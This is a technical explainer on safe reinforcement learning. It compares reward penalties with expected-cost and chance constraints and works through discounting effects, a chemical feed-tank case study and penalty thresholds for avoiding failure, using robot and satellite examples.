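# Safety-critical reinforcement learning: constraints, failure events and the limits of reward maximisation

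## Rewards, failure events and constraints: the background

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a computer program learns how to act by trial and error. The program takes an action, observes the result and receives a numerical score. Over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that bring higher scores. Researchers have applied the method to games, robots, medical treatment and the cooling of data centres. A bad result in a game does little harm, but one accident with a walking robot or a chemical plant can outweigh years of good service. The people responsible therefore also want to know how likely an accident is, which they cannot work out from the average score.

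A delivery robot has to cross a room to a door on the far side, and the shortest path runs past the top of an open staircase. The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, in this case the robot's position, speed and orientation. An *action* is a command to its motors. After each action the robot receives a *reward*, a number that its designer has chosen, such as ten points for reaching the door and a small deduction for every second on the way. The *controller*, which most of the literature calls a policy and writes as π, is the rule for choosing an action in each state. An *episode* is one complete run, from the starting position until the robot reaches the door, falls or runs out of time.

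A Markov decision process combines these pieces in one mathematical model, with a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function r(s, a), a discount factor γ and a table of probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The Markov assumption, named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, is that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Whoever defines the states must therefore include every feature of the situation that affects the probabilities. If the robot slides further when it brakes from high speed, speed has to be part of the state, or the probabilities will be wrong.

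The rewards of one run add up to its *return*, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. It keeps the sum finite when a task has no natural end, and it makes a quick arrival worth more than a slow one. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for 0.37 of its face value; with γ = 0.9 it counts for almost nothing. Wheels slip and people walk through the room, so the same controller earns a different return each time. The standard goal is the controller with the highest average:

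maximise J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here E is the average over all runs that the controller π might produce. The learner usually has no access to the table P. In one common family of methods, it estimates from experience the return that tends to follow each action in each state, and moves the controller towards the actions with higher estimates.

### Failure events and their probability

A failure event is an identified bad outcome that either happens in a run or does not. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, count as a failure any violation of the system's specification, the statement of what the system must and must not do. For the robot, the failure states are all those in which it has gone over the top step. If F is the set of failure states and H the last step that anyone is asking about, the failure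 probability is

p = P(sₜ ∈ F for some t ≤ H)

The failure event either happens or does not, unlike the return, which is a sum of many small amounts. A gain in one part of that sum can make up for a loss in another.

The probability that a robot falls depends on its controller as well as the machine. A robot that still tries random actions to learn has a different failure probability from the same robot running its finished controller.

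The probability of failure also depends on where the runs begin. Corso, Kochenderfer and Lee (2020), working on autonomous vehicles, showed that when the controller and the simulator both satisfy the Markov assumption, finding the distribution of failures reduces to estimating the probability of failure at each state. This probability differs between a robot that starts half a metre from the stairs and one that starts by the opposite wall. The overall probability is an average of these values, weighted by how often each start occurs, so it can be low even when failure is likely from a rare start. If one run in a hundred starts beside the stairs, and all of those runs but no others end in a fall, the overall probability is only 1%.

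The robot also faces disturbances it does not control, such as a wet patch, a faulty sensor reading or a child running across its path. Calculating the failure probability p requires a model of how often these disturbances occur and how large they are. An explainer from the Stanford AI Lab lists expert knowledge and real-world data as sources for this model. Any error in the model carries over into p, however many simulations are run.

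The time horizon matters just as much. Suppose the robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling on each crossing, independently of the others. Over 10,000 crossings, the chance of at least one fall is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Requirements for safety-critical equipment therefore specify a unit of exposure. For computers in civil airliners, a common requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight.

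### Four ways to write "do not fall"

The simplest way to include falls in the learning problem is to subtract a penalty for them from the reward. The alternative is to leave the reward unchanged and add a constraint. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common versions of this constraint. The table compares the penalty with three of the main types. In it, cₜ is a *cost*, a second signal that records unsafe steps separately from the reward; λ is the size of the penalty; and d, δ and ξ are limits set by the designer. In the last three rows, the goal is still to maximise J(π), and the formula gives the condition that the controller must meet.

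| Formulation | Formula | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | maximise E[Σ γᵗ(rₜ − λcₜ)] | Any amount of falling for which the extra reward makes up |
| Expected-cost constraint | E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d | Falls in some runs, as long as the average total cost stays within d |
| Chance constraint | P(sₜ ∈ F for some t ≤ H) ≤ δ | A fall in up to a share δ of runs, however bad each one is |
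| Every step, with certainty | P(cₜ ≤ ξ) = 1 for every t ≤ H | No step above the limit ξ; with ξ = 0 and a cost of 1 for a fall, no falls |

Suppose, for example, that the robot has two routes. The short one passes the stairs, earns 10 points on average before any deduction for falls, and ends in a fall 2 times in 100. The long one goes round the far side of the room, earns 6 points and never ends in a fall. A fall has a cost of 1 and ends the run, and there is no discounting.

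With a penalty of 100 points, the short route is worth 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 8 points. This is still more than 6, so the best controller takes the short route and falls in 2% of runs. The 2% results from the rewards, the penalty and the layout of the room rather than from a direct choice, so a designer who wants a different figure has to work backwards to the penalty that produces it.

Under an expected-cost constraint with d = 0.01, always taking the short route breaks the limit, while always taking the long route stays below it. The best controller chooses between them by tossing a fair coin at the fork, so the robot averages 8 points and falls in exactly 1% of runs. A chance constraint with δ = 0.01 gives the same answer here because a run contains at most one fall, so the average cost equals the probability of a fall. The 1% is the probability before the coin is tossed. If the toss sends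 the robot past the stairs, the probability of a fall is 2%.

The two constraints are not equivalent when the cost counts unsafe steps, as it often does. A limit of one unsafe step per run, on average, allows a robot that takes one unsafe step in every run. It also allows a robot that is safe in 99 runs and takes 100 unsafe steps in the next. Wachi and colleagues prove that, without discounting, the average number of unsafe steps is never smaller than the probability of at least one, so a limit on the count is a conservative substitute for a limit on the probability. With discounting, this guarantee no longer holds. At γ = 0.99, a fall at step 100 adds only 0.37 to the cost, so a controller whose falls all come at that step could fall in 2.7% of its runs and still meet a limit of 0.01.

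If every step must be safe with certainty, only the long route is allowed. If the floor is occasionally slippery everywhere, no route is allowed and the problem has no solution. The requirement makes most sense for quantities that the controller can reliably keep within limits. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a drone's altitude corridor and the torque in a robot's joints, where exceeding the limit even once can ruin the hardware. The survey also mentions that such a rule can be built into the reward by making every violation lead to an absorbing failure state, which the system never leaves, and attaching a heavy penalty to that state.

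One intermediate form of constraint requires the total cost of a run to stay within a budget in every run, not merely on average. Wachi and colleagues show how to turn this into a rule for single steps. Suppose the robot is allowed three steps per run in the strip of floor next to the stairs. The designer keeps track of the remaining allowance, which shrinks with each step the robot takes there, and requires that the cost of each step not exceed it.

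The choice of formulation depends partly on which problems can be solved. Wachi and colleagues call the chance constraint quite challenging to handle directly, and most work on it relies on approximations or extra assumptions, such as known linear dynamics. Their table of algorithms lists more than twenty works that use an expected-cost constraint and four that use a chance constraint. The chance constraint is therefore among the formulations with the fewest methods, although it most directly addresses how likely a fall is. Wachi and colleagues also say that the stricter formulations, which require safety with certainty, usually bring a lower reward.

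### The constrained Markov decision process

The expected-cost constraint owes its popularity to a well-developed theory. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, studied a single controller with several objectives at once, for instance short delays, few losses and high throughput. The controller minimises one cost while the others stay below fixed limits. With a reward in place of the first cost, this gives the form that most work on safe reinforcement learning now uses:

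maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]
subject to E[Σ γᵗ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ dᵢ for i = 1, …, m

Each of the m costs has its own limit. The robot might have one for falls, one for collisions with furniture and one for battery use.

The problem is tractable because the expected return and the expected costs are linear in the same variables. Let x(s, a) be the average discounted number of times that a run takes action a in state s. The expected return is then the sum of x(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions, and each expected cost is the sum of x(s, a) cᵢ(s, a). The requirement that the robot enters each state as often as the transition probabilities imply is also linear in x, so a standard linear programme can find the best controller if the problem is small and the probabilities are known. The probability of *ever* entering a failure state cannot generally be written as such a sum, because a second visit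 would increase the sum but not the probability. It can be written this way if the first failure ends the run.

The coin toss at the fork is typical of solutions to constrained problems. An ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has a best controller that picks one definite action in each state. Under constraints, the best controller may have to randomise. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) proves that with M constraints it needs at most M more actions than a controller without randomisation. With one limit on falls, the controller therefore has to randomise in at most one state, though engineers may find even that hard to justify to someone hurt by a fall.

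Larger problems call for a different method, which connects the constraint with the penalty. The learner maximises the penalised reward r − λc, and the penalty λ changes as training proceeds:

λ ← λ + α(average cost − d)

where α is a small step size and λ never goes below zero. While the robot falls too often, the penalty rises; once it falls less often than the limit allows, the penalty drops again. Kushwaha and colleagues describe λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier, as the price of violating the constraint. In the room with two routes the price settles around 200 points. Below that figure the learner prefers the short route and exceeds the limit. Above it the learner prefers the long route, never falls and leaves the allowance unused. The designer states the acceptable rate of falls, and the procedure searches for the price.

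### Changing the objective or changing the exploration

Constraints are one of several approaches to safe reinforcement learning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) groups these approaches by what they change. Some methods change the objective. They may judge a controller by its worst possible return, subtract a measure of risk from the average return, or impose constraints, and a few borrow measures from finance. Other methods keep the objective and change the exploration, which is how the learner chooses actions while it is still finding out what works. A robot that explores at random may fall down a staircase before it learns to avoid it. To prevent this, the designers can give it examples of safe crossings to start from, a teacher to consult, or an estimate of the risk to guide its exploration.

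The division is imperfect, as García and Fernández acknowledge, because a new objective also changes what the learner tries. It is still useful because safety during training and safety afterwards are separate goals. Wachi and colleagues found that algorithms with a limit on total cost are typically designed to meet it once learning has converged, while those with a limit on every step are typically designed to meet it during training as well. Falls during training are harmless when a robot learns in a simulator but are the main concern when it learns in a real building.

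García and Fernández wrote that the right threshold for a constraint is hard to pick, and that a limit on a long-run quantity does not prevent a fatal outcome in the short term. They also objected that such methods tie risk to the return or its variance, which does not suit most dangerous tasks. This last objection applies more to the work they reviewed than to a constraint on the failure event itself. But variance is a poor measure of danger, because it penalises unusually good runs as much as unusually bad ones, and a controller with low variance can still be very risky.

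### A wrong reward and an uncontrolled risk

One reason a robot may fall down the stairs is that its designer wrote the wrong reward. If the robot earns a point for every metre it travels, the controller that maximises reward drives in circles forever. Adding a limit on falls will keep it a safe distance from the stairs, but it will still drive in circles. Kushwaha and colleagues treat reward specification as a separate problem, complementary to safe reinforcement learning.

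The other reason can apply even when the reward accurately reflects what the owner gains and loses. Maximising the average return can still leave rare and very bad runs. García and Fernández reproduce a 1994 example by Matthias Heger that compares two controllers. Leaving aside a small discounted term that both share, the first earns 311 on average and 44 in its worst case, while the second earns 310 every time. The first controller is better by one point under the standard objective, so a learner that finds it has made no error.

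Designers can sometimes solve this problem by increasing the penalty for the bad outcome. But the penalty affects the average return, and policies with the same average return can have different probabilities of failure. With a penalty of 200 points for a fall, the robot's two routes both have an expected return of 6 points, even though it falls twice in every hundred crossings on one route and never on the other.

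## A chemical feed tank: limiting the probability of leaving the safe range

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling it and works best with a steady feed. The plants upstream deliver liquid unevenly, so engineers put a tank in front of the column to smooth the flow. The tank gets too full after a long spell of high inflow and nearly empty after a long spell of low inflow. Wendt, Wozny and colleagues (2001) looked for the settings of such a plant that use the least energy while keeping the tank level within its limits with high probability. Li, Wendt and colleagues (2002) also worked on this problem in *Optimal operation of distillation processes under uncertain inflows*. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) then used the same tank to test a reinforcement learner in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*.

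A run lasts 16 steps. The level starts at 0.4 and has to stay between 0.25 and 0.75. At each step the controller chooses the outflow, and the level changes by a tenth of the difference between what comes in and what goes out:

new level = old level + 0.1 × (inflow − outflow)

The target outflow is 0.8, and the reward at each step is −(outflow − 0.8)², so the best possible return is 0. The inflow is random. Its mean is 1.8 in each of the first two steps and 1.5 in the next two, falls to 0.2 by the ninth step and recovers to 1.2 at the end. Its standard deviation at each step is 0.05. Inflows at neighbouring steps have a correlation of 0.95, so if the inflow is unusually high at the start of a run, it tends to stay unusually high. The failure event occurs if the tank's level is outside the safe range at any step.

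### A perfect return and frequent failure

A controller that releases exactly 0.8 at every step earns a return of 0 in every run, the highest return possible. The table shows how often this controller fails, calculated from the published inflow figures. Geibel and Wysotzki did not report these results.

| Steps completed | Average level | Standard deviation | Chance of being above 0.75 | Chance of being below 0.25 |
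|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.010 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.019 | 30% | 0% |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.029 | 15% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.046 | 0% | 0% |
| 14 | 0.32 | 0.061 | 0% | 13% |
| 16 | 0.40 | 0.069 | 0% | 1% |

On average, 6.6 units flow in during the first four steps and 3.2 flow out, which raises the level by 0.34, to 0.74. The upper limit is then half a standard deviation away, and about 30% of runs cross it. The lean period that follows lowers the average to 0.32, and another 13% of runs fall below the lower limit. Because the inflows are strongly correlated, hardly any run crosses both limits. Altogether, although the controller has a perfect score, about 43% of runs leave the safe range.

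A better controller has to give up some reward. If it releases 0.85 in each of the first four steps, the chance that the tank is too full after step four drops from 30% to 6%, while squared deviation rises by 0.01. But the tank then holds less when the lean period begins, and the chance that it is too low after step 14 rises from 13% to 21% unless the controller holds some liquid back in between.

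Some learning methods try to avoid danger by preferring controllers whose returns vary little, or whose worst return is not too bad. These methods also miss the danger here, because the constant outflow has a return of 0 in every run. Geibel and Wysotzki confirmed this with an algorithm that Neuneier and Mihatsch published in 1999. Its parameter κ, which ranges from −1 (risk-seeking) to 1 (risk-averse), sets how much weight worse-than-expected results get relative to better-than-expected ones. A constant outflow of 0.8 produces neither, and the learner settled on it whatever the value of κ.

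Measures that use only the worst returns, such as the average of the worst 5%, do not help either, because that average is also 0. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that such methods typically measure risk over the accumulated return, when the question is whether an event happens.

Deducting a penalty from the return when the level leaves its range would make all these methods account for failure, although the size of the penalty would have to be chosen separately. Even with the penalty, the worst-case criterion would barely distinguish a controller that fails once in ten runs from one that fails once in a million. Normally distributed inflows have no upper bound, so every controller fails in some possible run, and its worst case is therefore a failure.

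Geibel and Wysotzki had another reason for not relying on a deduction. A chemical plant's reward might measure its yield, and its failure event might be an explosion. Combining them requires deciding how many tonnes of product an explosion is equivalent to, and there is no natural way to convert one into the other. A plant manager can more easily name an acceptable probability of an explosion. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore kept the return and the failure probability separate and asked the user for a limit on the failure probability.

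### Turning a probability into a sum

Geibel and Wysotzki call the states outside the limits error states. The *risk* of a state s under a given controller, written ρ(s), is the probability that a run starting from s ends in an error state. García and Fernández later adopted this definition in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014), where an error state is one in which control ends with damage to the learner or anything around it.

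Reinforcement learning estimates sums of rewards, so the probability first has to take the form of a sum. Two changes to the decision process achieve this. Every error state now leads to an absorbing state, whatever the controller does. And the move into that absorbing state carries a cost of 1, while every other move costs nothing. A run can make the move only once. Its total cost C, without discounting, is therefore

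C = 1 if the run fails, and C = 0 if it does not

and the average over all runs is

E[C] = 1 × P(failure) + 0 × P(no failure) = P(failure)

The expected total cost equals the failure probability, so the well-developed methods for constraining expected costs apply to a chance constraint without approximation. This equality depends on the absorbing state, because without that state the sum would count unsafe steps rather than failed runs.

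The identity also lets the learner improve its estimate after every step, without waiting for the end of the run. For any state that is neither an error state nor the end of a run,

ρ(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) ρ(s′)

where a is the action that the controller takes in s and the sum runs over all possible next states. The risk is 1 in an error state and 0 when a run ends safely. If the level moves from a state with an estimated risk of 5% to one with an estimated risk of 20%, the learner raises its estimate for the first state a little.

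A common alternative in control engineering is to use Boole's inequality, by which the probability of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the probabilities at the separate steps. An engineer who wants a total risk of at most 10% over 16 steps can allow 0.625% at each step. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) lists recent reinforcement learning methods that still rely on this inequality to keep the computation manageable. The bound is very conservative for the tank. Under the constant outflow, the chances of being out of range at each of the 16 steps add up to about 94%, more than twice the true failure probability of 43%, because a tank that is too full after four steps is usually still too full after five.

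### What discounting does to the estimate

The identity holds only if the discount factor for costs is 1. With a smaller factor γ, a failure at step T adds γᵀ to the total instead of 1. At γ = 0.99, a failure that is certain to happen at step 500 adds 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. The controller fails in every run, but a designer who read this total as a probability would conclude that it fails in only 0.7% of them.

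Discounting can also rank a less safe controller above a safer one. Suppose one controller fails in 2% of runs, always at step 10, and another fails in every run at step 500. At γ = 0.99, their discounted costs are 0.018 and 0.007, so a learner that minimises discounted cost selects the controller that always fails. A discount factor closer to 1 reduces the distortion. The failure at step 500 has a discounted cost of 0.61 at γ = 0.999 and 0.95 at γ = 0.9999.

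The discounted figure is still a probability, but of a different event. If the run has probability 1 − γ of stopping for some unrelated reason after each step, the discounted cost is the probability that the failure comes before the stop. At γ = 0.99 the average run lasts 100 steps, and very few runs last long enough to fail at step 500. Geibel and Wysotzki mention this reading, and *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) uses the same construction for the probability of staying safe. It makes sense for a machine that might really be switched off at any moment, but not for a process with a fixed duration, where the relevant probability is that of failing before the process ends.

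Pan and colleagues found the same shrinkage when they estimated the probability of reaching a goal without entering an unsafe state. If the goal is far away, the learned value can be small even when success is very likely. This error is cautious because it understates the chance of success, whereas discounting a failure probability makes a controller look safer than it is.

People discount anyway because it makes the equations easier to solve and learning more stable. Geibel and Wysotzki report that their algorithm can oscillate between controllers, and that discounting the risk prevents this but underestimates the risk. One compromise is to start training with a smaller discount factor and increase it to 1 as training goes on, as *λ-Reachability* (2026) does for the safety of humanoid robots.

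A factor of 1 can make a risk limit impossible to meet when a process has no end. If the tank ran for ever with normally distributed inflows, it would eventually leave its range under any controller, so the risk would always be 1. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, note that this happens under mild assumptions, and they argue for limits on whole runs of finite length. Some systems can stay safe indefinitely with positive probability, but computing a controller for them without cautious approximations was an open problem in August 2026, according to *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*. The tank runs for only 16 steps, so the problem doesn't arise, and Geibel and Wysotzki used a factor of 1 for both rewards and costs.

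### Searching for the right weight

The learner has to maximise the expected return V while keeping the risk ρ at or below a threshold ω. For a required reliability of 90%, ω is 0.1. Geibel and Wysotzki combine the two quantities into one score,

ξV − ρ

where the weight ξ (the Greek letter xi) is zero or more. The procedure has four steps.

1. Set ξ to zero. The return now counts for nothing, so the learner looks for the safest controller it can find.
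2. Let the learner practise on the process or a simulator. After every move it updates two functions, Q for the return that follows each action and Q̄ for the probability of failure that follows it. Both updates assume that the controller will next choose the action with the highest value of ξQ − Q̄.
3. Once learning has settled, read off the estimated return and risk from the starting state.
4. Raise ξ and go back to step 2. Stop when the risk passes ω, and keep the controller with the highest return among those below the threshold.

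The weight ξ is the reciprocal of the penalty λ, since dividing the score by ξ gives V − ρ/ξ. Raising ξ from zero therefore means starting with an infinite penalty on failure and lowering it. At ξ = 10, an improvement of 0.001 in the return offsets one more percentage point of risk. The search passes through the safe controllers first, which also shows early whether the threshold is achievable.

In the experiments, both risk and return rose with the weight ξ, though not smoothly. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore got better results by comparing returns among the acceptable controllers than by taking the largest acceptable weight. As the weight increased, the outflow moved closer to 0.8.

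### Results against the analytical method

Li and colleagues had solved the tank problem with a mostly analytical method that depends on assumptions about the inflow. Geibel and Wysotzki compared that solution with two learned controllers. The first, a closed-loop controller, observes the time and the current level before choosing each outflow. The second, an open-loop controller, fixes all 16 outflows in advance without observing the tank. Geibel and Wysotzki trained each type in 10 separate learning runs and tested every resulting controller in 1,000 further runs. The table gives the average total squared deviation from 0.8, so smaller is better, with the standard deviation across learning runs in brackets.

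| Method | 80% reliability | 90% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned, observes the level | 0.00758 (0.0019) | 0.02 (0.0048) |
| Learned, fixed schedule | 0.0104 (0.0003) | 0.0622 (0.0047) |

The controller that observes the level cut the deviation by 38% at 80% reliability and by 59% at 90%. Part of this advantage comes from the measurements, because the controller can release more only in runs where the tank is filling, while a fixed schedule has to make the same correction in every run. The optimisation problem from Li and colleagues is to find a fixed schedule, so the last row is the closer comparison. There, the learner did better than the analytical solution at 80% and worse at 90%. Learning made it easy to use information that the analytical solution left out, but it did not outperform analysis in general.

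The time and level alone do not satisfy the Markov assumption, because neighbouring inflows are correlated. A tank that has just filled faster than usual will probably keep doing so. When Geibel and Wysotzki added the two previous levels to the state, the combined score improved for many values of ξ. A longer history might have helped further, but every extra variable makes the networks harder to train. The fixed schedule already had this problem, because its state was the list of all earlier actions, with up to 15 entries. The lowest risk it reached in one series of experiments was 2.1%.

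A harder version of the task added limits on the concentrations of two substances in the tank. The controller could influence them only indirectly, through the outflow. Geibel and Wysotzki chose not to use a normal distribution for the inflow concentrations. Each run started with either a high or a low profile, with equal probability, as might happen if the upstream plants worked differently on different days. The algorithm needed no change because it only uses sampled runs. The lowest risk it found was 6.2%, so a user who required 95% reliability would have had to provide more measurements or accept a lower standard.

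Recent work still seeks to avoid assumptions about the noise. *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulates many runs, sorts them by how far each one exceeds or stays within a limit, and checks the value at the required percentile. This method also evaluates the chance constraint directly from samples, whatever the shape of their distribution.

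### What the search can miss

The algorithm considers only deterministic controllers, which always choose the same action in the same state. In the room with two routes, under a 1% limit on falls, a search restricted to such controllers would select the long route, which earns 6 points. A coin toss between the long route and the short one (10 points, 2% falls) would earn an average of 8 points and still meet the limit.

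The search can even miss the best deterministic controller. Suppose the room had a third route worth 7 points with a 1% chance of a fall. This route meets the limit and earns more than the long route. But the learner prefers it to the long route only if the weight is above 0.01, and to the short route only if the weight is below 0.0033. No weight meets both conditions, so the search never finds it. Geibel and Wysotzki acknowledge that their result is generally suboptimal for the constrained problem, and suggest that weights that vary by state might do better.

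Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues showed that, when the model is known, an exact solution is to choose at random between at most two deterministic controllers before the run begins and then follow the chosen one throughout. The controllers also need a yes-or-no memory of whether the run has already failed. In the tank, the absorbing state provides this memory, because the run ends once the level leaves its range.

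Engineers may have good reasons to refuse the randomisation. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. But finding the best deterministic controller under a limit on expected cost is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. This partly justifies using a heuristic. The 2024 paper also gives an efficient way to get close to the best deterministic controller under one such limit, and *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) extends the result to several limits at once and to chance constraints. These algorithms require a known model, whereas Geibel and Wysotzki's learner needs only experience.

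Better optimisation exposes a flaw in how the problem is defined. Rewards stop after a failure, and since every reward in this task is zero or negative, collecting none is the best possible outcome. A controller with a 10% allowance for failure can therefore improve its score by letting the runs that would need the largest corrections fail. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* with a simulated robot that had to reach a target with a probability of at least 60% while using little effort. In their simplest environment, failed runs used 0.96 units of effort on average and successful ones 16.38. In many of the failed runs, the robot had barely left its starting point. When they counted only the effort of successful runs in the objective, the failed runs used 6.85 units and came from risky manoeuvres near obstacles. In an environment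 with scattered obstacles, this objective also reduced the effort of successful runs from 9.21 to 7.04.

Geibel and Wysotzki proved that learning with a fixed weight converges to an optimal controller, but only for problems with a finite number of states and undiscounted returns. If the designer discounts the rewards but not the risk, later rewards count for less while a later failure still counts in full, so the same weight is no longer right at every step. The proof also doesn't cover the tank, because its level is continuous and the learning method uses neural networks. Training can be slow and can diverge.

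The reliability of a learned controller is therefore known only from tests after training. The 1,000 test runs were adequate for thresholds of 10% and 20%, because at a true risk of 10% the measured rate has a standard error of about one percentage point. They are much less informative about very safe controllers. Geibel and Wysotzki report a maximum reliability of 1.0 for the controller that observes the level, but a controller with a true failure rate of 0.3% would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 tests.

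## A two-state example: when a penalty for failure is enough

The controller that let the feed tank leave its safe range in 43% of runs lost no reward for doing so, because its reward did not count failures. The natural remedy is to penalise failure heavily. Many designers of learning robots choose a large penalty and raise it if the robot still falls. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) shows when this is guaranteed to work. A large enough penalty prevents all failures in a broad class of systems without randomness, but if the designer permits a small risk of failure, a penalty can be inadequate even in a system with two states and two actions.

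### States from which failure is still avoidable

Suppose the delivery robot can brake at 2 metres per second squared. At a speed of 2 metres per second, it needs one metre to stop. If it is heading for the stairs at that speed and is half a metre from the top step, no command to its motors can prevent a fall. At 1 metre per second, it would need only a quarter of a metre and could still stop. The *viability kernel* is the set of all states from which some controller can avoid failure forever. It includes the state where the robot is half a metre from the stairs at 1 metre per second, but not the one where it is at the same position at 2 metres per second.

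A rule against entering failure states is therefore not enough, because the robot may have no permitted action left by the time the rule applies. A safe controller has to keep the robot inside the kernel. The kernel's boundary depends on the machine and its surroundings, and engineers rarely know where it is. One attraction of a penalty is that the designer only has to mark the fall itself. The learner then discovers the boundary as the penalty lowers its value estimates for the states that lead to the fall.

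Massiani and colleagues consider systems in which each action in each state has exactly one result, and assume that a system that leaves the kernel fails within a fixed number of steps, T. They prove that there is then a finite penalty above which every controller that maximises the penalised return stays safe when started from any state in the kernel. Each of these controllers also achieves the highest return possible for a safe controller. Raising the penalty further does not reduce this return, because these controllers never fail and so never incur the penalty.

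### How large the penalty has to be

The proof compares the best possible future outside the kernel with the worst possible future inside it. Outside, a controller collects at most some reward R per step until it fails, and then pays the penalty λ, which discounting has reduced by a factor of γᵀ or less. Inside, the best safe controller earns a return of at least V, wherever it starts. Leaving the kernel is never worthwhile if λ is larger than

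λ₀ = [R(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (a − b)/γ − V] / γᵀ

where a is the highest reward for a move that ends outside the kernel and b is the lowest reward for a move that ends inside it.

Dividing by γᵀ means that slower failures need larger penalties to deter them. If the robot falls 50 steps after the mistake that made the fall unavoidable, a discount factor of 0.9 shrinks the penalty to about half a per cent of its original size, so the penalty has to be 1/0.9⁵⁰, or about 194, times as large to compensate. The table applies the formula to a task whose rewards all lie between 0 and 1, in the worst case, where the safe controller earns nothing.

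| Steps from the point of no return to failure | Threshold at γ = 0.9 | Threshold at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23 | 13 |
| 50 | 2,147 | 68 |
| 100 | about 418,000 | 177 |

The formula assumes the worst at every point, so a smaller penalty may be enough in a particular system. Its inputs are also hard to obtain in practice. It is more useful as a guide to what makes a penalty fail. One remedy that follows directly from it is to penalise the earliest sign of an unavoidable failure. Massiani and colleagues give the example of a robot that stands on a shelf and breaks when it hits the floor. In their model, with a fall lasting five time units, the penalty for hitting the floor has to exceed 295, but a penalty of about 1 is enough if the designer penalises crossing the edge of the shelf instead.

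The penalty needed depends on the ordinary reward as much as on the delay. In a simplified model of a satellite, failure means crashing or drifting out of radio range, and the task is to reach a particular orbit. Massiani and colleagues first gave a reward of 1 in the target orbit and nothing elsewhere, and found that any penalty above zero made the controller safe. They then rewarded the satellite for being near the right distance, whatever its speed. That reward is easier to learn from, but the satellite could collect it while heading for a crash, and the penalty had to be 111. With a reward that instead subtracted points for high speed and thruster use, the satellite lost points even while it was safe, and the required penalty was 136.

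Randomness can remove the guarantee. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to noisy systems as long as some controller can avoid failure whatever the noise. The feed tank has no such controller. For systems like this, they expect penalties to make the controller worse at its task, and they suggest setting a limit on the risk of failure instead.

Requiring a bounded time to failure also rules out some systems. A ball released near the top of a smooth hill takes longer to roll away the closer it starts to the summit, so no single T covers every starting point. Massiani and colleagues leave such systems for future work, along with controllers that use neural networks. Lowering a network's value estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others, so a huge penalty outside the kernel can distort the values inside it. Very large penalties can also make the learner explore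 badly. In practice the best penalty is only somewhat above the threshold, which engineers seldom know.

### When ending the run is a reward

A common way to make a robot hurry is to deduct a point for every step. Suppose the goal is 30 steps away, a crash ends the run and the penalty for crashing is 20. Without discounting, a robot that drives to the goal scores −30. A robot that crashes on its first step scores −1 − 20 = −21. A robot that maximises return will crash at once, because the 20-point penalty is smaller than the 29 further points it would lose by driving on to the goal.

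A penalty above 29 corrects this, in line with the theorem, but only for this distance. With a penalty of 50, the robot drives to a goal 30 steps away. If the owner moves it to a larger building where the goal is 60 steps away, driving scores −60 and crashing scores −51, so the robot crashes again. The danger is the same, but the penalty is now too small relative to the length of the journey.

Discounting can hide the problem. At γ = 0.9, the robot loses only 9.6 points over the 30 steps to the goal, but 19 points if it crashes immediately with a penalty of 20, so it drives to the goal. At γ = 0.99, it loses 26.0 points by driving and 20.8 by crashing, so it crashes. Raising the discount factor is the usual remedy for a penalty that arrives too late, but here it makes the controller unsafe. Massiani and colleagues found both effects in the shelf example, where the required penalty first fell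 and then rose as the learner's horizon lengthened.

The designer can avoid this problem by rewarding success or each safe step instead of penalising time. Rewards that are positive inside the kernel never raise the required penalty for failure. But they can create other problems, since a robot rewarded only for staying upright may do nothing else.

### Two states and a permitted risk

Massiani and colleagues' counterexample has one safe state and one failure state. In the safe state, the controller can stay, which earns nothing, or take a risky action, which earns 1 point and leads to the failure state. From there, the system moves to an absorbing state and incurs the penalty λ. The discount factor is 0.1, and the designer permits a risk of 0.01.

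In their calculation the controller chooses once, taking the risky action with probability θ. They discount the reward by one step, which gives an expected return of 0.1θ. They discount the risk in the same way, so it is also 0.1θ. The problem is then

maximise 0.1θ subject to 0.1θ ≤ 0.01

and the answer is θ = 0.1. The right controller takes the risky action 10% of the time. It fails in 10% of runs, although the limit is 0.01, because a failure one step ahead counts for only a tenth.

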